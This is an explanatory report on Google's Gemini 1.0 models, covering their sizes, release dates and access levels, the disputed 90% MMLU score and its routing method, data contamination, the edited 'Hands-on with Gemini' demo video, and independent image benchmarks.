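# Gemini 1.0: what it could do, and what outsiders could test

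## What Gemini 1.0 was and what Google disclosed about it

Gemini 1.0 is a family of AI models that Google announced on 6 December 2023. They are large language models, programs that learn from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets them answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. They also take in images, audio and video. The family comes in three sizes. Ultra is the largest, Pro is a cheaper and faster model for general use, and Nano is small enough to run on a phone. Teams across Google, including the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, built the models, which replaced an older model, PaLM 2, in Google's chatbot Bard.

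Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, announced the models together in *Introducing Gemini* (2023). They reported that Ultra beat the best earlier results on 30 of 32 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules) and scored 90% on a well-known exam benchmark. The leading model at the time was GPT-4, from Google's rival OpenAI.

People outside Google had limited means of checking this. A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold what it has learned. Ultra and Pro have closed weights, meaning that Google did not release them. Outsiders could use the models only through Google's chatbot or API, a programming interface that lets a developer's software send inputs to a model and receive its outputs.

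### Three sizes, several versions

Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gives a parameter count (the number of weights) only for Nano. Nano-1, for phones with little memory, has 1.8 billion parameters, and Nano-2, for phones with more, has 3.25 billion. Google made both by distillation, training a small model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. It then stored each weight in four bits, so the weights take up about 0.9 gigabytes for Nano-1 and 1.6 gigabytes for Nano-2.

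The sizes differed a lot in ability. On MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, Nano-1 solved 13.5%, Nano-2 22.8%, Pro 32.6% and Ultra 53.2%, each with four worked examples in the prompt. So a weak result for Pro, the size most outsiders could use, is poor evidence about what Ultra could do.

Google trained all the sizes on text, images, audio and video together. Pichai and Hassabis describe the usual approach until then as training separate components for each medium and joining them afterwards. A Gemini model receives video as a sequence of still frames, which can appear between passages of text in the same input. It receives sound as features from an earlier Google speech system rather than as a transcript, so the input can retain tone and other nuances.

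The models can handle 32,768 tokens at once. A token is a word or a piece of one, so this is very roughly 25,000 English words. To check that Ultra used the whole span, Google put pairs of keys and values at the start of an input, added long filler text, and asked for the value for a particular key. Ultra retrieved the correct value 98% of the time.

The names Ultra and Pro each cover several models, which makes test results harder to compare. Google trains the models in two stages. The first produces a pre-trained model, which has learned from the main body of data but has not been tuned to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. The second stage, post-training, adds that tuning. Google's staff and contractors collect typical prompts and train the model on examples of good answers. They also collect people's ratings of alternative answers and use them to train a second model to predict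 such ratings. Finally, they train the main model to give answers that the second model predicts people will rate highly. The result is the post-trained model, which is the version people use.

Google made two post-trained variants, Gemini API models for developers and Gemini Apps models for the chatbot. In the chatbot, the model is part of a larger system that filters and ranks its responses and connects it to tools such as Google Flights. A safety filter is a separate check that blocks some inputs before they reach the model or some outputs before they reach the user. When the chatbot declines to answer, a user often can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the input or output.

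The choice of version matters more for some skills than for others. Ultra scored 80.8% on a chart-reading benchmark both before and after post-training. But two versions of Gemini API Pro differed widely when Google tested them on questions with no valid answer, such as those based on a false premise. The version without special training for factual accuracy never acknowledged the problem, while the fully post-trained version did so 69.3% of the time. The fully post-trained version also answered inaccurately less often on a separate set of factual prompts (3.8%, against 6.7%). Someone testing "Gemini Pro" could have reported either set of results, depending on the version they used.

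Google also mixed the versions in its own results. In the main table of text benchmarks, footnotes mark the scores for code completion and translation as coming from post-trained API models. The image scores also come from post-trained models. Google tested different checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in its development) for different purposes, so two tests of "the API version of Ultra" may have used different weights.

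### Who could use which model, and when

Google released the Gemini 1.0 models in stages. On the day of the announcement, Pichai and Hassabis said that Bard would use Pro from that day and promised Ultra for early 2024, after more safety checks. Hsiao (2024) announced Ultra's release two months later in *Bard becomes Gemini*, when Google also renamed the chatbot Gemini. Developers got access on different dates, mostly through Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for businesses. The dates for Pro are in Google Cloud's *release notes archive*, its later *Vertex AI release notes* and its list of *model versions*. The date for Ultra comes from a news item, OODA Loop's *Google makes more Gemini models available to developers* (2024).

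| Date | Model | Who could use it | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 December 2023 | Pro, in a version tuned for Bard | Bard users, in English, in more than 170 countries and territories | Pichai and Hassabis |
| 6 December 2023 | Nano | Owners of the Pixel 8 Pro phone, for summaries of recordings and suggested replies | Pichai and Hassabis |
| Between the announcement and general release | Ultra | Customers, developers, partners and safety experts of Google's choosing | Pichai and Hassabis |
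| 13 December 2023 | Pro and Pro Vision | Developers, through the API, in preview | Google Cloud |
| 8 February 2024 | Ultra | Subscribers to Gemini Advanced at $19.99 a month, in English, in more than 150 countries and territories | Hsiao |
| 15 February 2024 | Pro and Pro Vision | All Vertex AI customers | Google Cloud |
| 15 February 2024 | Ultra | Vertex AI customers on a list that Google approved | OODA Loop |
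| 9 April 2024 | Pro, version 002 | Vertex AI customers, who could also tune it on their own examples | Google Cloud |
| 21 April 2025 | Pro and Pro Vision | Nobody: Google retired them from Vertex AI | Google Cloud |

Developers could use Ultra through the API only with Google's approval. Google described it as generally available "via allowlist", a phrase OODA Loop mocked, since general availability normally means that any customer can sign up. Techzine's *Google offers more developers access to Gemini models* also describes Pro as open to everyone and Ultra as limited to approved customers. On Google's developer forum, in *How can I get access to Gemini Ultra in Vertex AI*, zer0Tokens asked whether a startup had any chance of access, after a sales representative would say only that it went to "Select Developers" and enterprises. The reply said that approvals were at Google's discretion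 and suggested trying a newer model. An anonymous forum thread is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the other sources. Google Cloud's archive records both the preview and the general release of Pro but has no entry for Ultra, which is also missing from the list of retired models.

From 13 December, anyone could write a script to put thousands of test questions to Pro. Researchers without Google's approval could use Ultra only through a chat window, with Google's filters and tools around the model. This restricted access limited what they could learn about Ultra. Interest in Ultra also had little time to build, because on 15 February, a week after its public release, Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro and said that it performed at Ultra's level.

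Requests to Gemini 1.0 Pro on Vertex AI now fail because Google has retired the model, so researchers who doubt an old result can no longer repeat the test there. If Google had published the weights, researchers could have kept a copy.

Nano ran on the user's own device, so a copy of its weights sat on hardware that Google didn't control. This was never true of Ultra or Pro. Android developers could sign up for an early preview of AICore, a part of Android 14 that let their apps use Nano. Nano was by far the weakest Gemini 1.0 model, so it is the least informative about dangerous abilities.

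### What Google described and what it left out

The technical report gives many specifics about how Gemini was designed and trained. All the models use the transformer, the standard design for language models, in a form that generates output one token at a time. Parts of each model share some of the data stored while reading, which reduces the computing resources needed for long inputs. Google trained the models on its own chips, called TPUs. For Ultra, it used chips in several data centres, in groups of 4,096, and it reports that 97% of the elapsed time in its largest training run went into useful new steps, up from 85% in earlier work. Google expected a rare hardware fault, in which a chip produces wrong numbers without signalling an error, to affect training every week or two.

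Google did not disclose the basic quantities, though. The appendix to *Gemini* includes a model card for Ultra, a summary sheet that developers publish alongside a model. Google wrote "Not reported" for both "Compute Requirements" and "Model Stats". Compute means the total amount of calculation that training took. An outsider could estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and by the time they ran, but Google gives neither the number of chips nor the length of the run. For Pro, it discloses only that pre-training took "a matter of weeks" and a fraction of Ultra's resources.

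Google disclosed how it chose the amount of training data for its largest models, which would help a reader estimate their size. Google used the method of Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who worked out how to split a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more data. A common reading of their result is about 20 tokens of data per parameter. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters would need about 20N tokens and 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², operations. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters would need around two trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Ultra's parameter count, token count or compute would each have been enough to estimate the other two, but Google published none of them. This estimate doesn't work for the smaller models, because Google trained them on far more data than the rule suggests.

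Google also disclosed a fair amount about how it prepared the training data but very little about what the data contained. The data came from web documents, books and code, plus images, audio and video. Google filtered it for quality and for harmful material, removed the test questions it found, and chose the proportions by trying mixtures on smaller models. Towards the end of training, it raised the share of data from the domains it cared about most. It didn't name the sources or give the total size or the proportions it chose.

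That omission makes the benchmark scores harder to trust, as one of Google's own experiments shows. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test of common sense. Google trained the models for a hundred extra steps on website extracts that corresponded to HellaSwag's training questions, which it had kept out of the original data. Ultra then scored 96.0% and Pro 89.6%, compared with 87.8% and 84.7% in the main table. The comparison is loose, because the main table's scores come from prompts with ten examples and the experiment used one. Google concluded that benchmark results are "susceptible to the pretraining dataset composition". Outsiders don't know the composition, so they can't adjust the scores for it.

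Google has stayed about as reticent since. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, or CRFM, runs the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which asks each developer a fixed list of questions about its leading model and how it built it. Each question is worth one point, which the developer earns if its disclosure meets a written standard. In the December 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* covers a later model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the first 20 questions, all of them about training data, Google earned the point on five:

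- the name of its web crawler and how sites can opt out
- how users learn that Google trains on their data
- which models generate its synthetic data
- what that synthetic data is for
- why it filters and processes its data

It scored no points for the size of the data, the languages in it, the public datasets it was drawn from, or the compute used in the final training run.

Google defends some of these omissions on security grounds, arguing that details about training data would help attackers plant harmful material in it or extract private information. The argument has some force for a list of sources, since an attacker who knows which sites a developer relies on knows where to plant text. It is much weaker for the total size. The index requires that figure to only one significant digit, and it's hard to see how an attacker could use a number like "10 trillion tokens". Google gave no reason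 for withholding the size and answered only, "We do not disclose this."

### Three levels of access

Google left much about Ultra and Pro undisclosed, so what outsiders know depends heavily on the access they had to the models. Security researchers and AI testers sort access into three levels.

With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. With grey-box access, the tester also gets some internal information or limited means to retrain the model. With white-box access, the tester can inspect and change the model's internals.

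Nearly all the access in the calendar above is black-box, as was the access Google gave a few invited groups before Ultra's release. The exception is version 002 of Pro. From April 2024, customers could train it further on their own examples without seeing the weights, which counts as a modest form of grey-box access. Ultra's public release did not include comparable access.

The level of access matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could enable large-scale harm, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. An evaluator from outside the company that developed the model has to get the model to show the most it can do. This is called elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, extra tools or further training. With black-box access, the evaluator can't train the model further or look inside it. If the model then fails a task, it may lack the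 ability, or the evaluator may have missed it. The second case is a false negative, and the two can look identical from the outputs alone.

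## The 90% score on the MMLU exam benchmark

The ability a model shows depends on how testers question it, as the best-known number from the Gemini launch illustrates. Google reported that Ultra scored 90.04% on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam for language models. The MMLU paper had estimated expert human performance at 89.8%, so Pichai and Hassabis called Ultra "the first model to outperform human experts" on it. When testers asked the questions in a plainer way, the same model scored about 84%.

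*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the exam to measure what models learn from large bodies of text. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice papers for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exams. The 57 subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. The test has 14,079 questions according to the paper, but 14,042 in the released file. Researchers can use a separate set of about 1,500 validation questions to adjust their settings without using the test questions, and five more questions per subject as examples in prompts.

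Scores rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-3 got 43.9% in 2020. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported 67.6% for the model Chinchilla, already above the 63.4% that forecasters had expected for June 2023. Google followed that paper's rule for the amount of training data with Ultra. OpenAI then reported 86.4% for GPT-4. According to the news site The Decoder, Pichai put the standard two years before Gemini at 30 to 40%, which is too low, since GPT-3 had passed that level in 2020.

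### How Ultra reached 90%

Google calls its method "uncertainty-routed chain of thought". A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. For each question, the method works like this:

1. Ultra answers the question 32 times and writes out its reasoning each time. Each next word is partly a random choice, weighted by how likely the model rates it, so the 32 attempts can differ.
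2. A program counts how many attempts ended on each of the four options.
3. If the share for the leading option passes a preset threshold, that option becomes the final answer.
4. If the share falls short, the program ignores all 32 attempts and uses the greedy answer. This is the single answer the model gives when it always picks the likeliest next word, here without any written reasoning.

For each model, Google chose the threshold that worked best on the validation questions. It didn't publish the thresholds. The following two invented questions show what would happen if Ultra's were 60%.

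The first question is about a shop that cuts a price by 20% and later raises the new price by 20%. Is the final price the same as the original, 4% lower, 4% higher or 2% lower? Ultra's greedy answer is "the same", a tempting mistake. When it writes out the steps, most attempts take the price from 100 to 80 to 96. Of the 32 attempts, 27 (84%) end on "4% lower" and five on "the same". The 84% share passes the threshold, so the final answer is "4% lower", which is correct.

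The second question asks where the warring powers signed the treaty that ended the Crimean War: Vienna, Paris, London or Berlin. It requires no calculation, and an uncertain model can produce reasoning that leads to different answers. Thirteen attempts end on Vienna, eleven on Paris, five on London and three on Berlin. Vienna's share is only 41%, so the program falls back on the greedy answer. That answer is Paris, which is correct, whereas a plain majority vote would have picked Vienna.

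The fallback can also lower the score, because the leading option is sometimes right when the greedy answer is wrong. Routing helps only if the greedy answer is right more often than the vote on questions where the attempts disagree.

### Where the extra points came from

Google published enough of a breakdown to show how much each step contributed. These are the scores in *Gemini* for both models:

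| Method | Ultra | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five worked examples in the prompt, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% (OpenAI's figure) |
| Greedy answer | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Majority of 32 reasoned answers | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| Routing with 32 reasoned answers | 90.0% | 87.3% |

A plain majority vote over 32 reasoned answers raised Ultra's score one percentage point above its greedy score. Routing added another five points, or about 700 of the 14,042 questions.

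Written reasoning helped Ultra a lot when its attempts agreed and hurt it almost as much when they didn't. Routing and greedy answering differ only on questions where the attempts agreed strongly enough to pass the threshold, so the whole rise from 84.0% to 90.0%, a net gain of about 840 correct answers, comes from those questions. Routing and majority voting differ only on the remaining questions, where the majority vote got about 700 fewer right than the greedy answer. Majority voting includes both effects, which is why it gained so little.

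GPT-4 shows no such pattern. It already had its three-point gain from the 32 samples alone, and routing added nothing noticeable.

To explain why reasoning hurt Ultra on so many questions, Google offers only the intuition that reasoned answers may be worse than the model's most likely answer when the attempts are inconsistent. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), an independent study of Gemini Pro and rival models, also found that chain of thought lowered some MMLU scores. It attributes this to MMLU mostly testing knowledge, where reasoning may not help much. That is plausible for the benchmark as a whole, but it doesn't explain why reasoning hurt Ultra but not GPT-4, since both were tested on the same exam.

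The two scores for GPT-4 without sampling are also odd. Google measured 84.2% with greedy answers, 2.2 points below the figure OpenAI had reported with five examples. Google doesn't explain the gap, which could come from different prompts or a different version of GPT-4. If Google's prompts suited GPT-4 poorly, the routed score of 87.3% may be too low as well.

### The argument over the comparison

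Most people saw a simpler version of the result. On its Gemini web page, Google listed Ultra's 90.0% beside GPT-4's 86.4% and noted in a footnote that earlier models had used different prompting techniques. Ultra's score came from routing over 32 attempts per question, while GPT-4's came from a single answer per question, with five examples in the prompt.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It's Better Than GPT-4?* called the comparison flawed and included a reply from Jeff Dean, one of Gemini's technical leads. Dean pointed out that the technical report compares the two models using the same method, with scores of 90.04% for Ultra and 87.29% for GPT-4. But the same table also gives the five-example scores, where GPT-4 is ahead. The leader's margin is about 2.7 points with either method.

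The 32 in "CoT@32", Google's label for the method, is the number of attempts at each question. The label is easy to misread, and some of the criticism rested on that mistake. The newsletter article *Google's Multimodal Challenger* mistakenly said that Ultra had 32 examples in its prompt while most models had five, and called the achievement misleading for that reason.

Google's method is reasonably defensible. The company printed the unfavourable five-example scores in its main table, and the full breakdown was already in the appendix of the December 2023 version of *Gemini*. It applied the same method to GPT-4, with a threshold tuned for that model. It properly tuned the thresholds on validation questions, since tuning on the test questions would have inflated the score.

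The five-example format is also just a convention. In the procedure that Hendrycks and colleagues used, the model writes no reasoning. The tester checks which of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates as most likely to come next. This works for recalling a fact but is a serious handicap on a problem with several steps. Pichai and Hassabis argued that the new approach lets Gemini "think more carefully" instead of relying on a first impression.

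The higher score is the better measure of the most a model can do. Ultra scored 84% and 90% with the same weights, so a tester who had stopped at the greedy answer would have missed six points of ability, even on an ordinary exam where the right answers were known and nobody was trying to hide anything. Tests for dangerous capabilities are usually harder to get right.

However, the score is a poor guide to everyday use, because routing uses up to 33 answers per question and a chatbot user normally gets one. The score also lacks the footnote that marks results from post-trained models, so it probably comes from the pre-trained Ultra, which the public never used.

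Microsoft, OpenAI's close partner, soon took the record back. *Steering at the Frontier* describes how Microsoft applied Medprompt, a prompting method it had developed for medical questions, to a November 2023 version of GPT-4. The model scored 89.1% with five calls per question and 89.56% with 20. Microsoft then added a simpler kind of prompt and a rule for combining the two kinds of output, which raised the score to 90.10%. The work took "just a couple of days". Microsoft noted that the Gemini team had used a related method.

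GPT-4's new lead over Ultra was 0.06 points, or about eight questions, which is too small to tell us much about the two models. The result is more useful for showing that GPT-4, too, could score several points higher than it did in the standard format. Outsiders couldn't fully repeat Microsoft's result at the time because it relied on confidence scores that OpenAI's public API didn't yet provide.

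### How solid is the human-expert figure?

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the 89.8% expert score without giving experts the exam. Where they could, they used the 95th-percentile score among human test-takers on the real exam behind a subject, which was around 87% for the US medical licensing exams. Where no such data existed, they made what they call "an educated guess". They did give the questions to crowd workers without special training on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who scored 34.5%.

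Ultra beat the expert estimate by 0.24 points, or about 34 questions. That is about one standard error, a measure of how far luck in the choice of questions tends to move a score. The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.25 points for p = 0.9 and n = 14,042. Even if the expert estimate were exact, a model exactly that good would score 90.04% or more about one time in six. The estimate is also partly guesswork, so "outperformed human experts" is stronger than the evidence supports. It would be fair to say that Ultra scored about as high as a rough estimate for strong exam candidates.

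Some of MMLU's official answers are also wrong. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 randomly chosen questions in each of the 57 subjects, 5,700 in all. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. Virology was by far the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the sampled questions, and in roughly a third the official answer was wrong. In some chemistry questions that originally ran over several lines, part of the question had ended up as option A. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that appears nowhere. In formal logic, the answer key marks one formula as right and an equivalent formula with different brackets as wrong.

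An error rate of 6.49% is 27 times Ultra's margin over the experts and means that about 900 questions are flawed. These flaws can change rankings. When Gema and colleagues counted only the virology questions without errors, Google's later Gemini 1.5 Pro moved from 28th place to fifth, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B moved from 16th to joint first.

These errors can lower or raise a model's score. The expert figure comes largely from results on real exams, so mistakes made when students copied the questions don't lower it, but they do lower the score of any model that knows the right answer. A human expert who sat MMLU itself would also lose marks to them, and might well finish below 89.8%. But a model that has memorised a wrong official answer can earn marks by giving it. Gema and colleagues found that models did as well or better on the flawed questions in professional law and formal logic, and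 suggest memorisation as a possible reason.

By 2026, MMLU no longer separates the leading models, a condition that Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call saturation.

### Contamination

Memorisation is one symptom of data contamination, the presence of test questions, or text close to them, in a model's training data. A contaminated score overstates how well the model would do on new questions of the same kind. MMLU is clearly at risk, because its questions came from free websites and Google trained Gemini on web documents. Google removed the test questions it found, but it still discovered minor problems after training and decided not to report results on some benchmarks, such as LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

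Google's HellaSwag experiment suggests that removing test questions from the training data may not be enough to prevent inflated scores. Training on web extracts that corresponded to HellaSwag's training questions raised Ultra's score on the separate validation questions from 87.8% to 96.0%. Ultra appears to have gained these eight or so points from text of a similar style from the relevant websites, without training on the questions it had to answer.

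The two scores probably understate the effect of the extra training, because the prompt included one worked example for the higher score and ten for the lower. GPT-4 scored 95.3% with ten examples, according to OpenAI, and 92.3% with one when Google tested it. If Ultra also does worse with fewer examples, the extra training added more than eight points.

The experiment is convenient for Google, because GPT-4 beat Ultra by 7.5 points on HellaSwag, and the result suggests that GPT-4's training data may have included such extracts. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it did. But the same doubt applies to Ultra's MMLU score. If a little related text can move a score by eight points, a difference in training data could easily explain Ultra's 2.7-point lead over GPT-4.

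### Ultra's other results

MMLU was one of the 30 benchmarks on which Google reported a record for Ultra. The table compares some of the other results with two sets of GPT-4 scores, one from *Gemini* and one that Microsoft published in its reply.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Ultra | GPT-4, in Google's table | GPT-4, from Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMMU | College-level questions about images | 59.4% | 56.8% | no score |
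| GSM8K | School arithmetic problems | 94.4% | 92.0% | 95.27% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 53.2% | 52.9% | 68.42% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | A mix of difficult reasoning tasks | 83.6% | 83.1% | 89.0% |
| HumanEval | Writing short Python programs | 74.4% | 67.0% | 87.8% |
| Natural2Code | Writing Python programs, on unpublished problems | 74.9% | 73.9% | no score |

Many of Ultra's leads are tiny. On MATH and BIG-Bench Hard, it is ahead by half a point or less. Google also tried 150 recent problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, where Ultra solved 32% and GPT-4 30%, a difference of about three problems. In the count of 30 records out of 32, a small lead counts the same as a lead of seven points.

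On the two programming tests, Ultra leads GPT-4 by 7.4 points on HumanEval and by one point on Natural2Code. HumanEval has been on the web for years, while Google wrote Natural2Code itself from sources outside the web, so its problems should not be in any model's training data. Contamination could explain the difference if Ultra's training data included more HumanEval material than GPT-4's. The difference could also arise because Google took GPT-4's HumanEval score from OpenAI's earlier report but measured the Natural2Code score itself in November 2023, by which time GPT-4 may have improved.

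Microsoft's figures make the more mundane explanation look likely. Microsoft reported that GPT-4 scored 87.8% on HumanEval and 68.42% on MATH, both with no examples in the prompt. Weeks earlier, Google had measured 52.9% for GPT-4 on MATH, with four examples. The gap between the two MATH scores is more than 15 points, much larger than most of the leads in Google's table. The name GPT-4 covered several versions, as did the name Ultra, and the prompts also differed. Microsoft had its own reasons to want high scores for GPT-4, but it published scripts so that others could repeat its work.

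The MMMU result repeats the MMLU dispute on a smaller scale. In the technical report's introduction, Google gives Ultra's score as 62.4%, more than five points above the previous best. Ultra's score uses the most common of 32 answers to each question, while the previous best, from the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, uses single answers. When both models give one answer, Ultra leads by 2.6 points overall and in four of the six disciplines, not the five Google counts. GPT-4 is ahead in science and business. Pichai and Hassabis were more careful in their announcement than Google was in the report, and used the single-answer score of 59.4%.

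Even with the narrower leads, Ultra roughly matched GPT-4 across a wide range of tests, which no other Google model had done. That result doesn't depend on the MMLU record.

### Google could test GPT-4, but outsiders could not test Ultra

Several of GPT-4's scores in *Gemini*, including the routed MMLU score, are marked "self-collected via the API in Nov, 2023". OpenAI sold access to GPT-4, so Google could run its own tests on it. No independent researcher could do the same with Ultra on launch day. In *Gemini vs. GPT4* on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, patrickvonplaten asked whether Gemini was better than GPT-4 and whether people had done subjective evaluations. Another user replied with the scores that Google had reported under comparable conditions, and doubted that anyone had access to the larger Gemini models "for actual testing".

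Readers therefore had to trust Google's scores for Ultra in every comparison. They couldn't ask Ultra any MMLU questions, let alone repeat the 32 attempts. Google's account of the method omits the threshold, the exact prompts and a list of the questions Ultra got right. With that list, outsiders could at least have checked whether Ultra matched the official answers suspiciously often on questions where those answers are wrong.

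Outsiders could test Pro a week later, and their result was slightly worse than Google's. In Google's table, Pro scores slightly higher on MMLU than OpenAI's cheaper GPT-3.5, with 71.8% against 70%, but *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* found that it scored slightly lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Ultra's public release in February 2024 didn't make the 90.04% much easier to check. Repeating the full test means collecting up to 33 answers to each of 14,042 questions, or about 463,000 answers. The tester also needs to control how randomly the model picks its words, to get both varied answers and a greedy one (made by always picking the most likely word) from the same weights. This can't be done through a chat window. Customers Google approved for API access to Ultra could have tried, but they would have had to guess the prompts and the threshold, and may not have had the same version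 of the model.

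## The "Hands-on with Gemini" video and outside tests of images and video

Along with the benchmark scores, Google released a launch video called "Hands-on with Gemini". In it, a person talks while drawing, moving objects around and making hand gestures, and a synthetic voice replies as if Gemini were watching and listening. The voice recognises a duck in an unfinished sketch, follows a ball of paper under one of three moving cups, and appears to invent a geography game when shown a map. The video had 1.6 million YouTube views when the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reported that Gemini had not responded to voice or video.

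Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, first reported this. A Google spokesperson told her that the company had made the video by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text", according to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google's Tricky Gemini Demo*. Gemini's answers were also in text.

Google did disclose some of this. The video's opening caption mentions showing Gemini "a series of images", and another notice says Google shortened sequences throughout. The YouTube description adds that Google cut the delays and shortened the replies, and links to a blog post about how it made the video. But viewers had to click "more" to see that part.

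### How much the prompts helped

The blog post *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), by a creative director at Google, includes many of the prompts. The rock, paper, scissors scene differs most clearly from the video. In the video, a hand silently makes a series of gestures and the voice quickly names the game. In the post, Gemini first gets each gesture as a separate picture. It describes the flat hand correctly, mistakes the fist for a person knocking on a wooden door, and takes the two raised fingers for the number two. It names the game only when it gets all three gestures together, with the text "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a game."

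Google gave Gemini a lot of help by picking the three relevant moments out of continuous footage, putting them together and telling it that they belonged to a game. Gemini only had to recognise a very well-known combination, which it did. Chen doesn't report how Gemini did without the hint. The reply in the video, "I know what you're doing! You're playing Rock, Paper, Scissors!", is longer than the one in the post, so it can't be a shortened version of it. It may come from another attempt.

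The prompt for the cup game included even more hints. It numbered the three positions and described the starting state as "empty, empty, ball". Two worked examples followed, each with pictures of a swap, the numbers of the cups that changed places and the ball's new position. For the third swap, Gemini got only the pictures. It correctly answered that cups 1 and 3 had changed places and that the ball had moved from position 1 to position 3.

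Gemini didn't have to find the ball in this version, because the text gave its position. Three cups allow only three swaps, and the examples had shown two of them, so Gemini could have got the answer by picking the third. Chen acknowledges that Gemini sometimes fails at this game, especially when two empty cups change places, but doesn't give a failure rate.

In the map scene, the person asks for a game idea based on what Gemini sees, but in Chen's post, Google supplies the rules and examples of a wrong and a right guess. Gemini then writes a clue about kangaroos and koalas and judges from still images whether a finger is pointing at Australia. The BBC called this impressive, but not the same as inventing the game.

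### The criticism and Google's defence

Olson (2023), in *Google's Gemini Is Impressive But OpenAI Still Leads This Race*, called the video "a feat in spin". The technology news site TechCrunch called it "faked" and kept the word after a Google spokesperson asked for a change. It pointed out that the spoken question about a drawing of the planets leaves out the typed prompt's hint to consider the distance from the sun.

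Google's main defence was that the material was genuine. It told the BBC that the video showed "real prompts and outputs from Gemini". Robison (2023), in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, reported for Fortune that Hsiao, who ran Bard, told a conference that the video was "completely real" apart from some shortening. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, made the weaker claim that it illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like".

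Vinyals also posted a clip of Gemini answering the planets question without the hint about the sun, but according to TechCrunch, earlier instructions had told Gemini it was an expert on planets and should consider the sequence of objects. Android Authority's *Google's Gemini AI is impressive, but that viral demo isn't completely real* (2023) adds that the written reply took four to five seconds.

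The defence is probably right about the outputs, and even TechCrunch accepted that Gemini seemed to have produced them. But the main complaint was about the inputs. Viewers thought they were seeing a model follow speech and live video, when Google had given it selected stills and written hints. The notice that delays had been reduced and replies shortened arguably added to the misunderstanding, since Pixel Envy took it to mean that the rest was a real interaction, only sped up.

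Hsiao's claim that the prompts were real is harder to assess. The spoken prompts in the planets and map scenes don't match the published ones. Google may have run the shorter spoken prompts too, since Chen presents only "some of the prompting approaches" behind the video.

The National Advertising Division, a US advertising watchdog, asked whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responds to voice and video, and how fast. Google agreed to remove the standalone video from search results, and the inquiry ended without a ruling on the merits of the claims, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024). People can still watch the video alongside the post that explains it. The law firm Kelley Drye reports in *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry* that the watchdog was not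 concerned that the video would mislead people in that setting.

### Why a demonstration is not a test

A demonstration proves that a model did something at least once with a particular input, but not how often the model succeeds, because the developer chooses which attempts to show. Assembly's *Google Faces Backlash for Fabricating AI Interactivity* describes the video as successful responses that Google had edited together.

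This selection can hide a high failure rate. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 10% of the time therefore has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. If a video showed only a successful attempt, this model would look the same as one that nearly always succeeds. Google didn't publish the number of attempts behind each scene.

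In a test, the tester fixes the tasks and scoring rule in advance, counts the failures, and reports the prompts so readers can see how much help the model had. A test can still be sound if the model had help, because help can bring out the most a model can do, as with Ultra's MMLU score. Even a single success can be important evidence of a dangerous capability.

### Independent tests on images

On launch day, nobody outside Google could use the public chatbot to check the video's claims. Google's *Bard gets its biggest upgrade yet with Gemini* announced Pro for text prompts only, with other kinds of input "coming soon". Understanding AI's reviewer was eager to try images and audio but had to leave the question open in *Google Gemini and the future of large language models*. A week later, developers got access to Pro Vision, Pro's image version, and several research groups soon compared Gemini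 with GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

*A Challenger to GPT-4V?* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used MME, a benchmark with 14 sub-tasks. Each picture comes with two questions, one whose correct answer is "yes" and one whose correct answer is "no", so a model that always says "yes" scores poorly. The score for a sub-task is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of pictures for which both answers are correct. The maximum is 200, and random guessing scores about 75.

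| MME sub-task | Gemini Pro | GPT-4V |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 14 together | 1,933.4 | 1,926.6 |
| Recognising celebrities | 147.4 | 0 |
| Positions of objects | 90 | 95 |
| Numerical calculation | 77.5 | 130 |
| Reasoning about code | 85 | 170 |
| Translating text | 145 | 75 |

Gemini Pro scored 6.8 points higher than GPT-4V, but only because GPT-4V refused to name real people and so scored zero on the celebrity sub-task. Without that sub-task, GPT-4V leads by about 140 points. Guessing would have scored well above zero, so the zero reflects OpenAI's policy and doesn't measure how well GPT-4V recognises faces.

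Both models did little better than guessing on the positions of objects. Fu and colleagues also asked who was standing on the left-hand side of a particular person in a photograph. Gemini got this wrong and still confused left and right after two worked examples, while GPT-4V learned from them. The planets scene in Google's video depends on the left-to-right order of drawings, so one success is weak evidence that Gemini can judge positions reliably.

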